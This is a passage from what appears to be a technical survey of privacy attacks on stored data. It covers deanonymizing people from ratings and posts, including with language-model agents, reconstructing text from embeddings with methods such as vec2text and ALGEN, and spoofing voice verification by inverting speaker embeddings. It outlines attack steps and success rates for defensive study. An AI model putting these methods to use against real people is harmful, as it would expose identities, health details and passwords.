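An attacker who knew eight ratings, two of them possibly wrong, and their dates to within 14 days could identify 99% of records. Two ratings with dates accurate to within three days were enough to identify 68%. Narayanan and Shmatikov suggest that an attacker might learn this much from a chat with a colleague.

To attach names, the researchers compared the records with public ratings by a few dozen users of the film website IMDb. For two users, the best-matching record scored 28 and 15 standard deviations above the runner-up, while for nearly all the others the gap was 2 or less. Nobody could confirm the two matches, and the sample was too small to show how many subscribers were exposed. But the two users' public ratings had apparently led to their private ones, from which a reader could guess at their politics and religion.

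Language models have since made this kind of attack easier to carry out. In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents general instructions in plain language and asked them to match noisy ratings to records in pools of 1,000 Netflix subscribers. With only two ratings, an agent running GPT-5 found the right record 79.2% of the time, compared with 56.0% for the 2008 method, or 60.2% with a looser setting for dates. An agent running Claude 4.5 found it only 53.3% of the time, so the advantage depended on the model.

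Ko and colleagues also tested an agent on search histories that the internet company AOL released in 2006. They filtered out histories in which users gave away their own names, then picked 40 that repeatedly mentioned particular places, jobs or interests. The agent searched the web and made ten identifications that the researchers could corroborate from public evidence.

### Finding the person behind an online account

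The Netflix attack needed columns of films, ratings and dates, but most writing online has no such structure. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) used language models to link people through ordinary posts. They reported recall (the share of people with a true match whom the attack correctly identified) and precision (the share of its guesses that were correct).

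| Task | Candidates | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the person behind a Hacker News profile by searching the web | Anyone on the open web | 67% of 338 people | 90% |
| Find the Hacker News account of someone with a known LinkedIn profile | About 89,000 | 45.1% of 987 people | 99% |
| Match a Reddit user's earlier and later comments | 10,000 | About a third of 5,000 people | 99% |
| Match a user's comments in different Reddit film forums | 9,781 | 2.8% | 99% |

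Hacker News is a discussion site popular with programmers, and LinkedIn is a professional network where most people use their real names. To link accounts on the two sites, a language model summarized each person's activity, and another model turned the summaries into embeddings. For each LinkedIn profile, a search found the 100 nearest Hacker News embeddings. A language model then picked the most likely account or none, and a stronger model checked the choice and gave a confidence score.

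The embedding search alone, which picks the nearest vector, identified only 4.4% of people at 99% precision, and an adaptation of the Netflix method identified 0.1%. Adding the reasoning steps to the search raised its result to 45.1%. So a developer who reports that nearest-neighbor matching usually picks the wrong person has not ruled out linkage, because the right person may still be on the shortlist.

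People who write more are also easier to link. In the film forums, at 90% precision, recall was 3.1% for users who had mentioned just one film in both places and 48.1% for those who had mentioned at least ten.

These rates may well be lower for people who are trying to stay hidden. The Hacker News users had publicly linked their own LinkedIn profiles, and the researchers removed the links and other direct identifiers before testing. Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that people who post such links are probably easier to find than most. The researchers also tried to identify 33 scientists from real interview transcripts that the AI company Anthropic had released with identifying details removed. They believed they had correctly named nine, but had to judge the matches by hand.

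In the LinkedIn test, recall fell fairly slowly as the pool of candidates grew. At 90% precision, it fell from 68.3% with 1,000 candidates to 55.2% with 89,000. Lermen and colleagues projected recall of about 45% with a million candidates by drawing a straight line against the logarithm of the pool size. Rocher and colleagues found that this method could be badly wrong.

Matching is harder when the person may not be in the pool at all. In the main tests every person had a true match, so the tests did not measure how often the attack names a match for someone who has none. Lermen and colleagues estimated that even if only one Reddit profile in 10,000 had a match, the attack could find about 9% of those matches at 90% precision. That result would require fewer than about one false match per million profiles without a true match. The test had only 5,000 such profiles, far too few to establish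 a rate that low.

### Vectors from an unknown model

So far, the attacker has been able to run the model that made the stored vectors. A company might keep that model secret, hoping to make a stolen table useless, since different models usually give the same text completely different vectors.

*Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents vec2vec, a method that can get around this obstacle for text. The attacker has vectors from the unknown model and can make new ones with a known model, but has no text embedded by both to show how their vectors correspond. The method relies on the two models arranging meanings in similar patterns. If both place complaints about bills near complaints about refunds and far from recipes, software may be able to line up the patterns without using the meaning of any individual vector.

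vec2vec trains a network to translate each set of vectors into a shared space and out again into either model's format. Four requirements guide the training:

- A second network, trained to spot translations, should be unable to tell them from real vectors.
- A vector that goes into the shared space and back to its own format should return almost unchanged.
- So should one that goes to the other model's format and back.
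- Vectors that were close together before translation should stay close together afterward.

Jha and colleagues trained the translator on a million passages per model, with no passage in both sets. They then translated vectors of new passages and checked whether the nearest of the known model's 8,192 candidate vectors came from the same passage. It did in 82–100% of cases when the models were built on different underlying networks. Models built on the same network produced such similar vectors that matching worked almost perfectly without translation.

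The results were much weaker on unfamiliar material. When Jha and colleagues applied the same translators to medical records, accuracy between models built on different networks fell to 1–60%. The attack also needs many vectors. In one test, 50,000 vectors from the unknown model gave 81% accuracy, but 10,000 gave only 1%. Training took one to seven days on a graphics processor and often failed. Of 15 attempts with one pair of unrelated models, only three reached 80% accuracy. The researchers kept the best of several runs, but an attacker with no matching pairs could not measure accuracy directly and would need another way to choose the best run.

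A simpler method soon removed some of these obstacles. *mini-vec2vec* (Dar, 2025) groups each model's vectors into clusters and matches the clusters by their distances from one another. It then finds and repeatedly refines a rotation that lines up the two sets. With about 26,000 vectors from each model, the method took less than ten minutes on an ordinary processor and matched 96–100% of passages. But both sets came from the same collection of questions and answers. An attacker would need text resembling the hidden documents, which is easier to find for customer complaints than for a hospital's notes.

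Some theory supports the idea that separately trained models arrive at similar patterns. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) proves, under idealized conditions, that models of one family learn the same embedding up to a rotation. The proof covers a different family from the text models that vec2vec translated, so it does not guarantee the attack will work on a particular company's vectors.

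Keeping the model secret therefore does little to protect a large table of ordinary text embeddings. Voice vectors may be different, because Jha and colleagues tested only text models and one model trained on both text and images. Translating embeddings was harder with that last model, and accuracy ranged from almost zero to 72%.

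## Reconstructing text from embeddings

Embedding inversion recovers what a text said from its vector, whereas linkage identifies whose record the vector belongs to. In the disputed phone bill example, a thief who takes only the text embeddings may be able to read the complaint, even though the stolen table contains no words.

### Why a vector narrows down the text

Training doesn't force an embedding model to preserve every word, and nothing guarantees that two different texts get different vectors. An attacker therefore can't simply run the model backward, as one would unzip a file. But the attacker can search for a text whose vector matches the stolen one:

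x̂ = the text x that maximizes cos(φ(x), e)

Here e is the stolen vector, φ(x) is the embedding model's vector for a text x, and cos is the cosine similarity used for matching voices.

An attacker can't feasibly try every possible text, because a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens allows about 10¹⁴³ strings of 32 tokens. Almost all of these are gibberish, and most of the rest are unrelated to the stolen vector. *Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion* (2025) bases its attack on two regularities: natural language is predictable, and embedding models put texts with similar meanings near each other. For example, the vector of a complaint about a roaming charge is close to those of other complaints about roaming charges, though few of them mention a week in Portugal and a bill for €84. An attacker can use a language model to avoid gibberish and the stolen vector to guide the search toward the right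 meaning.

### How vec2text works

Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023), in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, turned this search into a practical attack called vec2text. The attacker holds a vector and can send texts to the model that made it. Beforehand, the attacker embeds millions of texts and uses the resulting pairs of texts and vectors to train two language models. The attack then runs as follows:

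1. The first language model writes a guess from the stolen vector alone.
2. The attacker sends the guess to the embedding model and gets its vector.
3. The attacker subtracts this vector from the stolen one, which shows how far off the guess is and in what direction.
4. The second language model receives both vectors, the difference between them and the words of the guess, and writes a corrected text.
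5. The attacker repeats steps 2 to 4, for up to 50 rounds in the experiments.

Morris and colleagues demonstrate the process on a Wikipedia sentence about Nabo Gass, a glass artist.

| Round | Date of birth | Birthplace | Description | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 August 1974 | Erlangen | Artist | 0.85 |
| 2 | 18 August 1954 | Egeland | German painter and glass artist | 0.99 |
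| 3 | 25 August 1954 | Ebingen | German painter and glass artist | 0.99 |
| 4 | 25 August 1954 | Ebingen | German painter and glass artist | 1.00 |

By the third round every fact was right, and the guess lacked only a comma. The fourth round supplied it.

A single line of guesses can get stuck, so the attacker can also use beam search, which refines several guesses at once. With eight guesses, for example, the second model writes eight corrections of each, and the attacker keeps the eight whose vectors are closest to the stolen vector.

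In the best-known result of the 2023 experiments, vec2text recovered 92% of texts exactly. The texts were 32 tokens long (about 25 words), came from the same collection of Wikipedia passages as the 5 million used for training, and were embedded with an open model called GTR-base. The 92% result also required beam search. Without it, 50 rounds of correction recovered 40.6%, and the first guess alone was never exactly right. *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings* (Seputis, Li and colleagues, 2025) repeated the test with the same trained models and recovered 94%.

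Most of this success comes from repeatedly comparing the vector of each guess with the stolen vector. In a version of the attack without beam search, 50 rounds of correction raised exact matches from 1.5% to 52.0%. The attack did about as well even when it began from random tokens. When Morris and colleagues trained a corrector without the vectors of its own guesses, it produced only 4.2% exact matches.

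Two unrelated texts can have similar vectors, and earlier research had produced such "collisions" on purpose. Morris and colleagues found no evidence that collisions interfered with reconstruction. When a reconstructed text's vector was very close to the stolen one, its wording was nearly always close to the original too.

### Measuring a reconstruction

Researchers score inversion attacks in several ways, usually on a scale from 0 to 100:

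- Exact match is the share of texts that the attack reproduces completely.
- Token F1 measures how many tokens the original and the reconstruction share, in any order. BLEU looks for matching runs of consecutive words, and ROUGE-L for the longest series of words that appear in both texts in the same order.
- Cosine similarity compares the vector of the reconstruction with the stolen vector.
- Entity recovery counts particular details, such as names, organizations and dates.

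None of these directly measures harm. Suppose a caller says, "My doctor diagnosed epilepsy after a seizure at work," and two attacks reconstruct the sentence differently.

| Reconstruction | Exact match | Token F1 | ROUGE-L | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I had a seizure and I now have epilepsy | No | 33 | 22 | Right |
| My doctor diagnosed anemia after a fall at work | No | 78 | 78 | Wrong |

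The attack with much lower scores is the one that reveals the caller's condition. A table of embeddings could therefore leak every diagnosis in it even if the average exact-match rate is zero.

Morris and colleagues tried to reconstruct 32-token extracts of hospital notes from their embeddings. Other researchers had replaced the patients' names in the notes with invented ones, and each extract contained at least one name. The attack reproduced only 26% of the extracts exactly, but it recovered 89% of the full names. The reconstruction of one note about a baby slightly misspelled the surname and scrambled some abbreviations, but it still showed that the baby was on a breathing tube. The attack did worst on specific medical descriptions, such as "hypoxic", so a high score for names doesn't mean that it recovered everything clinically important.

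The zero-shot attack in *Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion* had a token F1 of only 21.6 on emails from the energy company Enron, embedded with the gte-Qwen model, but 92% of its reconstructions counted as leaking information from the original email.

Overlap scores can also miss a reconstruction in another language. *ALGEN* (Chen, Xu and Bjerva, 2025) describes a French phrase about an organic compound containing only carbon that was reconstructed as an English phrase about a chemical compound made of carbon. The two phrases share almost no words, but an English-speaking attacker would read the reconstruction more easily than the original.

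Cosine similarity has the opposite weakness, because it can be very high when an important detail is wrong. The second guess about Nabo Gass scored 0.99 even though it had the wrong birthday and town.

*Protection Is Not One Event* (2026), a survey of ways to protect systems that search document collections, points out that a low score also means little if the attack would have failed on unprotected vectors too.

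### How the attacker's requirements fell

Early inversion attacks reconstructed text much less completely than later ones. According to *Inverting Multi-Vector Visual Document Indices* (2026), an attack that Song and Raghunathan published in 2020 recovered 50–70% of a sentence's words but not their order.

vec2text recovered whole sentences but needed millions of training pairs. This sounds like a serious obstacle, and later papers often describe it as requiring a huge leak. But anyone allowed to query the embedding model can make the pairs from public text. Morris and colleagues put the cost of embedding 5 million documents of 70 tokens each at $35 at 2023 prices. Training their slowest model took about two days on four graphics processors.

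The requirement matters more when the attacker can't query the model and has only a few texts that leaked together with their vectors. ALGEN, the attack that Chen and colleagues developed, works with a thousand such pairs or fewer. The attacker first trains a text generator on 150,000 public texts, using an embedding model of the attacker's own choice. The attacker then runs the leaked texts through that model, so that each has two vectors, e_V from the victim's model and e_A from the attacker's. The next step is to find the matrix W that makes

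Σ ‖e_A − e_V W‖²

as small as possible, with the sum running over the leaked pairs. This is ordinary linear regression and takes one calculation. Multiplying a stolen vector by W converts it into approximately the vector that the attacker's model would have produced, and the generator turns that into text. (vec2vec makes a similar conversion with no matched pairs, but needs far more stolen vectors.)

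With 1,000 leaked pairs of text and embedding, ALGEN scored about 41 on ROUGE-L against two OpenAI models. Its upper limit was about 54, the generator's score on vectors from the attacker's own model. ALGEN scored just over 20 with 30 pairs and about 10 with one. Chen and colleagues describe the single-pair attack as partially successful, but random vectors scored 7, so one pair added very little.

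Even with 1,000 pairs, ALGEN recovered the general subject better than the details. For one of the OpenAI models, ALGEN's F1 score for named entities was 22 overall, 34 for organizations and 14 for dates. An attacker might learn which company a complaint was about but not when the dispute happened.

The zero-shot attack of 2025 needs no leaked pairs of texts and embeddings, and no training specific to the embedding model. The attacker has a stolen vector and can query the model that made it. An ordinary language model generates possible continuations of a text, and beam search keeps those whose vectors are most similar to the stolen one. The attack then repeatedly paraphrases and corrects the result. On passages from MS MARCO, a collection of web text, its token F1 was 50–60.

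*Zero2Text* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2026) also uses an untrained attack, but one that relies less on the victim's model. A language model proposes possible next words, and the attacker embeds the resulting texts with a local model. A regression similar to ALGEN's predicts what the victim's model would return for each text. The attacker sends only the most promising candidates to the victim's model and uses the embeddings it returns to improve the regression before choosing the next word. Because this happens separately for each stolen vector, the attacker doesn't need to know what kind of text to expect.

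Zero2Text scored 26 on ROUGE-L for MS MARCO passages embedded with OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large, compared with 15 for ALGEN and 9 for vec2text. However, the test conditions favored Zero2Text, because Kim and colleagues gave the two older attacks only 1,000 training pairs, taken from a different collection of texts. Vec2text normally uses far more. The comparison therefore shows which attack works best for someone with little data, but not which is strongest overall. A developer who tried only this undertrained vec2text could wrongly conclude that the embeddings were safe.

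Zero2Text sent the embedding model an average of 2,180 sentences, or about 14,000 tokens, for each text it attacked. At the 2023 price that Morris and colleagues quote, this would cost about 0.14 cents. Inverting a table of a million vectors would cost about $1,400 and require sending about 2 billion sentences, which a provider could notice or limit. The method is therefore better suited to reading a few chosen records than a whole database.

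*Embedding Inversion via Conditional Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Xiao, 2026) presents a method that doesn't query the embedding model during the attack. It starts with a row of blanks and fills in all the positions together over eight passes, using the stolen vector in each pass. It got 81.3% of tokens right in 32-token texts for the open model Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, and 75–79% for two other embedding models. The attacker has to embed about 2 million texts for training, as with vec2text, but can do so long before stealing anything, so the attack still works if the company or its provider later blocks access to the embedding model.

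| Attack | What the attacker needs besides the stolen vector | Test | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| vec2text (2023) | Millions of training pairs, and queries during the attack | Wikipedia passages, GTR-base | 92% exact match |
| ALGEN (2025) | Up to 1,000 leaked pairs and 150,000 public texts | General web text, OpenAI models | ROUGE-L 41 |
| Zero-shot inversion (2025) | Queries during the attack | MS MARCO passages | Token F1 50–60 |
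| Zero2Text (2026) | About 2,180 queried sentences per text | MS MARCO passages, OpenAI model | ROUGE-L 26 |
| Masked diffusion (2026) | About 2 million training pairs, and no queries during the attack | 32-token texts, Qwen3 model | 81% of tokens |

The scores come from different measures and different texts, so they can't be used to rank the attacks. But the near-perfect reconstructions came from an attacker with millions of training pairs, while the attacks that required the least mostly recovered the gist and some of the wording.

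### Newer commercial embedding models

Much of this research attacked GTR-base or OpenAI's older ada-002 model. In *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, Elaasar and Lopes (2026) trained vec2text against two newer commercial models, OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small and Mistral's mistral-embed, with GTR-base for comparison. They tested 800 texts of 60 to 80 characters in each of five categories. One category, instructions, consisted of requests like those people type to an AI system. The table gives the share of texts that the attack recovered exactly, ignoring capital letters and stray spaces.

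| Kind of text | text-embedding-3-small | mistral-embed | GTR-base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health-related instructions | 47.4% | 31.6% | 14.8% |
| General instructions | 24.5% | 18.5% | 11.1% |
| Paraphrased general instructions | 19.8% | 12.6% | 8.1% |
| Wikipedia passages | 14.4% | 9.9% | 9.0% |
| Short pieces of computer code | 9.8% | 7.0% | 6.0% |

So a company can't assume that a newer commercial model protects its customers' text better than an older one. Texts that the attack failed to match exactly may still expose private information. Elaasar and Lopes give an illustrative pair in which a question about early signs of type 2 diabetes was reconstructed as one about its symptoms and treatment. The reconstruction changed the wording and scope but kept the name of the disease.

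Elaasar and Lopes acknowledge several limitations. The health-related texts were requests containing words such as "symptom" or "vaccine", so they don't represent patients' records. Many may have followed familiar patterns, such as asking for the symptoms of a disease, making them easier to guess. The researchers didn't count how many names, numbers or other sensitive details the attack recovered. They trained each attack once, so small differences between models may be due to chance, and the models might rank differently under another attack.

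It also lacked a test with shuffled vectors, which would have shown how much the language model could guess without the right vector. Guessing may have raised the overlap scores, but it alone can hardly explain why nearly half of the health-related requests were reconstructed word for word.

However, the attack made at most five rounds of corrections and did not use beam search, which had more than doubled the exact-match rate for GTR-base in 2023. Elaasar and Lopes say that more training or a longer search might change the rates.

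Short requests like these resemble the rewritten customer questions in the *Call2Instruct* pipeline. Its database kept the text next to the vector, so a thief could read the text without inverting the vector. But if the company deleted the text and kept the vectors, they would still encode the kind of short text that vec2text reconstructs best.

### What makes inversion harder

Long passages are harder to recover exactly. When Morris and colleagues attacked OpenAI's ada-002, exact matches fell from 60.9% for texts of about 32 tokens to 8.0% for texts of about 81. Token F1, which measures overlap with the original text, fell much less, from 96 to 84. On 128-token news passages from outside the training collection, vec2text had a token F1 of 51.5, and Seputis and colleagues measured only 36.4 when they repeated the test. Common words such as "the" and "of" could account for much of an overlap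 that low. Many embedding models accept thousands of tokens, but Morris and colleagues tested nothing longer than 128.

The attacker also does better with a model trained on texts of about the same length as the target texts. On ada-002 vectors of 32-token texts, Seputis and colleagues tried a version of vec2text trained on passages of up to 128 tokens, and it recovered 4.8% of the texts exactly. The version trained on 32-token texts had recovered 60.9%. A company that embeds a whole call as one vector is therefore less exposed than one that embeds each sentence, although splitting documents into short passages often improves search.

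Attacks that depend on training work less well on unfamiliar subjects. When Chen and colleagues trained ALGEN on a different collection, its ROUGE-L score on web passages embedded with ada-002 fell from 24 to 19. Zero2Text, which adapts to each vector separately, did about equally well on web passages and biomedical abstracts embedded with text-embedding-3-small.

An attack can sometimes recover text unlike the text it was trained on. Seputis and colleagues embedded real passwords from a 2015 leak with ada-002 and attacked them with a version of vec2text trained on ordinary web passages. It recovered exactly 36% of the weak passwords, 22% of the medium ones and 4% of the strong ones. A version trained on Wikipedia passages for GTR-base recovered none. Customers sometimes type passwords into support chats, and a table of embeddings could expose some of them even to an attack that wasn't trained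 on passwords.

Reconstructing text is hardest for an attacker with no access to the embedding model. vec2text, zero-shot inversion and Zero2Text all send new texts to the model during the attack, and masked diffusion needs the model to create its training pairs. A company that runs a private model and guards it well can block these methods, but it must also keep texts from leaking together with their vectors. One attack, TEIA, trains a substitute for the hidden model on several thousand leaked pairs and never queries the original. Its reconstructions are poor. *Embedding Inference Attack* (Raelijohn, Gambs and Rajotte, 2026) cites ROUGE-L scores of 22 and 13 for TEIA on two collections embedded with an OpenAI model.

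Many companies use a commercial embedding model that anyone can pay to query, so their only protection is that the attacker may not know which model it is. Raelijohn and colleagues show that a search system can reveal the model. Their attacker sends unusual queries, such as random letters, and sees only which documents come back, not their order or scores. The attacker then runs the same queries through each candidate model and rules out those that would have returned different documents. This works only if the attacker has the documents being searched and the right model is among the candidates. An attacker wouldn't have a company's private archive of calls but might have the text of its public help page, and the company may well use the same embedding model for both.

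Companies can also blur the vectors themselves by adding noise, though attackers can train on noisy vectors in response, as in *Denoising-Aware Inversion* (2026).

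## Recovering speakers and speech from voice features

Like text embeddings, voice features can reveal what someone said, but they can also reveal who said it. A caller can't change a leaked voice the way they can change a leaked password, so a developer who replaces recordings with features still needs to protect the speaker's identity as well as the words.

### What each kind of voice feature keeps

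Voice pipelines commonly keep five kinds of feature:

- Pitch and energy measurements record how high and how loud a voice is, either moment by moment or as averages over a call. They contain no words.
- A spectrogram records how much energy the sound has at each frequency from moment to moment. It keeps most of what a listener would hear, including the words and the voice.
- A speaker embedding is a single vector that represents the voice in a whole stretch of speech. Voiceprint lawsuits are concerned with measurements of this kind.
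- Self-supervised speech features come from networks such as HuBERT and WavLM, which learn from unlabeled recordings by predicting hidden stretches of speech. They provide a new vector many times a second.
- Discrete tokens replace each moment of sound with an entry from a fixed list. Acoustic tokens come from a neural codec, such as Meta's EnCodec, that compresses audio. Semantic tokens are meant to keep only the spoken content.

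Spectrograms and acoustic tokens offer the least protection. Software can generate speech from a spectrogram, and the codecs that produce acoustic tokens come with decoders that turn the tokens back into sound. Anyone who steals a table of EnCodec tokens can run the public decoder and listen to the recordings.

Much of the evidence about what the other features reveal comes from research on voice anonymization. Most anonymizers split a recording into features for the words, the pitch and the speaker. They replace the speaker features with those of another person, real or invented, and generate new speech from the combined features. If an attacker can still recognize the original speaker, the identifying information must have come from the features the anonymizer kept or from how it chose the new voice.

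Researchers usually measure the attacker's success by the equal error rate (EER), the error rate at the similarity threshold θ where the attacker's software makes both kinds of mistake equally often:

EER = P_fa(θ) = P_miss(θ)

Here P_fa is the share of different-speaker pairs that the software accepts, and P_miss is the share of same-speaker pairs that it rejects. An EER of 0% means perfect recognition, and 50% means the attacker does no better than chance.

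*The VoicePrivacy 2026 Challenge Evaluation Plan* (Miao, Tomashenko and colleagues) gives EERs for several anonymizers tested on audiobook recordings. The attacker had retrained a speaker recognizer on each anonymizer's output. The table also gives the word error rate, roughly the share of words that speech recognition software got wrong.

| What the anonymizer kept | Language | EER | Word error rate |
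|---|---|---|---|
| Everything (original speech) | English | 3.9% | 1.8% |
| Semantic tokens | English | 14.3% | 5.9% |
| Transcript and sound lengths, with altered pitch and energy | English | 16.9% | 4.3% |
| Content features rounded to a fixed set, and pitch | English | 21.3% | 4.4% |
| Everything (original speech) | Average of four | 5.5% | 5.7% |
| HuBERT features and pitch | Average of four | 2.4% | 10.0% |
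| Transcript and sound lengths, with altered pitch and energy | Average of four | 11.8% | 31.0% |
| Transcript only | Average of four | 40.5% | 22.0% |

The system that kept HuBERT features and pitch gave no measurable protection, since the attacker made fewer errors on its output than on the original speech. Some clues may have come from how the system picked its replacement voices. But *The Third VoicePrivacy Challenge* (Tomashenko, Miao and colleagues, 2026) describes similar leakage from anonymizers that chose the new voice at random. Although these systems replaced every WavLM vector with an average of the most similar vectors from the new speaker, the EER typically stayed below 10%, compared with 4.6% for unaltered speech.

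Semantic tokens hid the speaker better, but far from completely. In the system that used them, only the tokens came from the original recording, and the attacker still achieved an equal error rate (EER) of 14.3%. A developer who keeps semantic tokens therefore can't assume that they describe only the words.

The systems in the last two rows both generated speech from a transcript in an invented voice. One also copied the length of each speech sound from the original recording, along with the pitch and energy, which it randomly altered. Its EER was 11.8%. The other estimated all of these from the text, and its EER was 40.5%. So pitch, energy and timing can help identify people even after software has replaced the sound of their voices. Averages of these measurements over a whole call would probably reveal much less, but the tests did not cover them.

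Keeping only the transcript did not always hide the speaker's identity. The transcript-only system had an EER of 46–47% for French, Spanish and German, but only 22.7% for English. The evaluation plan does not explain the difference. The words themselves may have revealed the English readers' identities, since someone who records an audiobook reads many passages from the same story. A customer who calls repeatedly about the same dispute would leave similar clues.

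All these figures describe an attacker who has only the generated speech. Someone who steals the features themselves might do better.

### An audit of audio encoders

In *How Much Audio Is Left in an Embedding?* (October 2026), Glytsos and McFee measured how well software could rebuild recordings from the output of four audio encoders. Their audit used music from which software had removed the vocals, so its percentages do not apply directly to speech.

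For each type of encoder output, the researchers retrained an existing audio generator to turn that output back into a five-second clip. They trained on about 220,000 tracks, then rebuilt clips from 26,367 tracks by other artists. The last column of the table shows how often a rebuilt clip was closer to its source than to any other clip in the test.

| Encoder | Purpose of its training | Numbers kept per clip | Source ranked first |
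|---|---|---|---|
| VGGish | Classifying sounds | About 800 | 0.4% |
| CLAP, one vector per clip | Matching sounds with text | 512 | 0.6% |
| CLAP, one vector per second | Matching sounds with text | 2,560 | 2.4% |
| ConvNeXt, averaged over frequency | Classifying sounds | About 13,000 | 9.4% |
| ConvNeXt, with frequency detail | Classifying sounds | About 90,000 | 35.2% |
| EnCodec | Compressing audio for playback | 96,000 | 89.4% |

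Clips were easier to rebuild when the same encoder kept more detail. The encoder's purpose probably matters too, because EnCodec keeps only slightly more numbers than the detailed version of ConvNeXt, but its clips were far easier to match to their sources.

The low scores do not show that the smaller embeddings are anonymous. Random guessing would pick the right source about 0.004% of the time, so even VGGish's score of 0.4% was about 100 times better than chance. Clips rebuilt from the smaller embeddings often had the wrong notes or timing but a similar mix of instruments. Glytsos and McFee used the same kind of generator throughout to compare the encoders fairly. An attack designed for one encoder might recover more, as EnCodec's own decoder did when it matched every clip to its source.

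Speech would probably follow the same broad pattern, so one vector per call would reveal less of the sound than fifty vectors per second. Only a test on speech could show how many words or voices an attacker would recover.

### Turning a speaker embedding into a voice

A speaker embedding reduces a stretch of speech to one vector and discards most of what the person said, so someone who steals the embedding is unlikely to recover a conversation from it. But they may be able to use it to generate new speech that a recognition system accepts as the speaker's.

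This attack, speaker inversion, uses an inverse model. The inverse model takes a speaker embedding e and generates audio whose own embedding is close to e:

F(F⁻¹(e)) ≈ e

Here F is the speaker recognition model and F⁻¹ is the inverse model. The audio only has to produce the right embedding. It does not have to repeat anything the person said, and it may not sound like the person to a human listener.

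Some voice-cloning programs also generate speech from a speaker embedding, but Hwang, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *Scores Know Bob's Voice* that the three they tested inverted embeddings poorly. When these programs turned a person's embedding into speech, the recognizer's similarity scores looked like those for two different people. The researchers then retrained one of the programs to make each generated voice match its embedding and to keep voices that were close together before inversion close together afterward.

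In March 2026 they reported using this inverse model to impersonate people without any recording of them. They targeted voice verification systems, which store an embedding for each enrolled user and compare new speech with it. The attacker knows that the victim is enrolled but doesn't have the stored embedding. The attacker can submit audio under the victim's name and see the similarity score the system returns.

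Each score shows how similar a known voice is to the victim's hidden one. With enough scores, the attacker can estimate the victim's embedding, much as distances from several known towns can locate a place on a map. The inverse model then generates speech from the estimate. The attacker estimates the embedding with a different recognition model from the target's, so the method relies on the two models arranging voices similarly. The vec2vec attack relies on the same kind of similarity between text models.

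The attack's best result against five open-source English systems was a 91.65% success rate, with 50 score queries and the looser of two acceptance thresholds.

| Systems | Success at the looser threshold | Success at the stricter threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Five English systems | 62–92% | 17–60% |
| Two Chinese systems | 71% and 88% | 4% and 17% |

Against one system, the attack succeeded 91.65% of the time with the new inverse model but only 16% of the time with the best existing voice-cloning program.

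The stricter threshold gave much less protection against a second version of the attack, in which software repeatedly adjusted the generated voice according to the scores. This version succeeded against all five English systems for all 100 sampled targets, at both thresholds. It needed an average of about 300 queries at the looser threshold and 800 at the stricter one.

The attack works only if the attacker can see similarity scores and the service allows enough attempts against one account. Hwang and colleagues point out that a service may send the scores over the network even if its app displays only "accepted" or "rejected". They tested no commercial services because they could not get permission, and they did not try to defeat liveness checks, which look for signs that a live person is speaking. In a brief test, one deepfake detector flagged their audio less often than ordinary cloned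 speech, but they caution against generalizing from this result.

A company that stores speaker embeddings faces a related risk. Someone who stole the embeddings would not need to estimate them from scores, and could try to build an inverse model for the recognizer that made them.

### How much the attacker knows about the anonymizer

The VoicePrivacy challenges, a series of research competitions that began in 2020, test whether anonymizers can hide speakers. The attacker has an altered recording and some reference recordings of a known person, and tries to determine whether that person is the speaker. The organizers have used attackers with three levels of knowledge:

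- An ignorant attacker does not know that anyone has altered the speech, and compares it with ordinary recordings of the person.
- A lazy-informed attacker runs the reference recordings through the same anonymizer first, but uses a recognizer trained on ordinary speech.
- A semi-informed attacker also retrains the recognizer on speech from the anonymizer. This attacker still doesn't know which replacement voice the anonymizer chose for each recording.

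An anonymizer can seem to protect speakers fully against an ignorant attacker but protect them poorly against a semi-informed one. *The VoicePrivacy 2020 Challenge* (2021) reports that many systems had equal error rates (EERs) above 50% against the ignorant attacker, meaning the attacker did worse than random guessing. The best EERs were 33–43% against the lazy-informed attacker and 16–26% against the semi-informed one.

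A company should therefore assume that attackers can get its anonymizer, especially if the software is public. An employee could use the company's own copy, and an outsider could use a published one to produce unlimited training data for an attack.

Even a test with a semi-informed attacker can be too easy to pass, because the result also depends on how good the recognizer is. Of the 36 anonymizers that 13 teams submitted to the 2024 challenge, six had EERs of at least 40%. In a follow-up competition, 11 teams attacked four of those six and three of the organizers' own systems. In *The First VoicePrivacy Attacker Challenge*, Tomashenko, Miao and colleagues (2025) report that the best attacks lowered the EER by 7–18 percentage points. For all but one of the anonymizers, the winning attack adapted an existing recognizer to the altered speech.

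The organizers' accounts differ on how much protection remained. The 2025 report puts the best anonymizers above 25%. In the 2026 paper, Tomashenko and colleagues say in one place that every system stayed at or above 20%, but in another that attacks pushed four leading systems below 20%. The higher figures fit the 2025 results better, since a fall of 18 points from 40% leaves 22%. By any of these accounts, the systems were much less safe than the original test had suggested.

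For the 2026 challenge, the organizers built a stronger attacker. They started with WavLM, a model already trained on 94,000 hours of speech, and trained the recognizer on about 9,000 hours of speech in which software had changed the speaker's voice. They then adapted it to each anonymizer. The next table compares the attacker's results with those in *The VoicePrivacy 2024 Challenge Evaluation Plan* (2024) for the same three anonymizers and recordings. The 2024 figures are averages of the results for women and men.

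| What the anonymizer kept | EER, 2024 attacker | EER, 2026 attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript and sound lengths, with altered pitch and energy | 25.2% | 19.1% |
| Semantic tokens | 32.7% | 18.0% |
| Rounded content features and pitch | 34.4% | 24.2% |

The semantic-token system went from clearly safer than the transcript-based one to slightly less safe. A developer who chose between them using the 2024 results might have picked the less safe one.

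Another difference is that the 2026 test also compared women with men, who may be easier to tell apart. But the EER for unaltered speech rose from 5.7% to 7.3%, so an easier test is unlikely to explain the whole drop.

Mistakes in testing can also make an anonymizer look safer than it is. One of the six highest-scoring systems in 2024 did not alter the attacker's training recordings the same way as the test recordings. Tomashenko and colleagues warn that this may have weakened the attacker and exaggerated the system's privacy.

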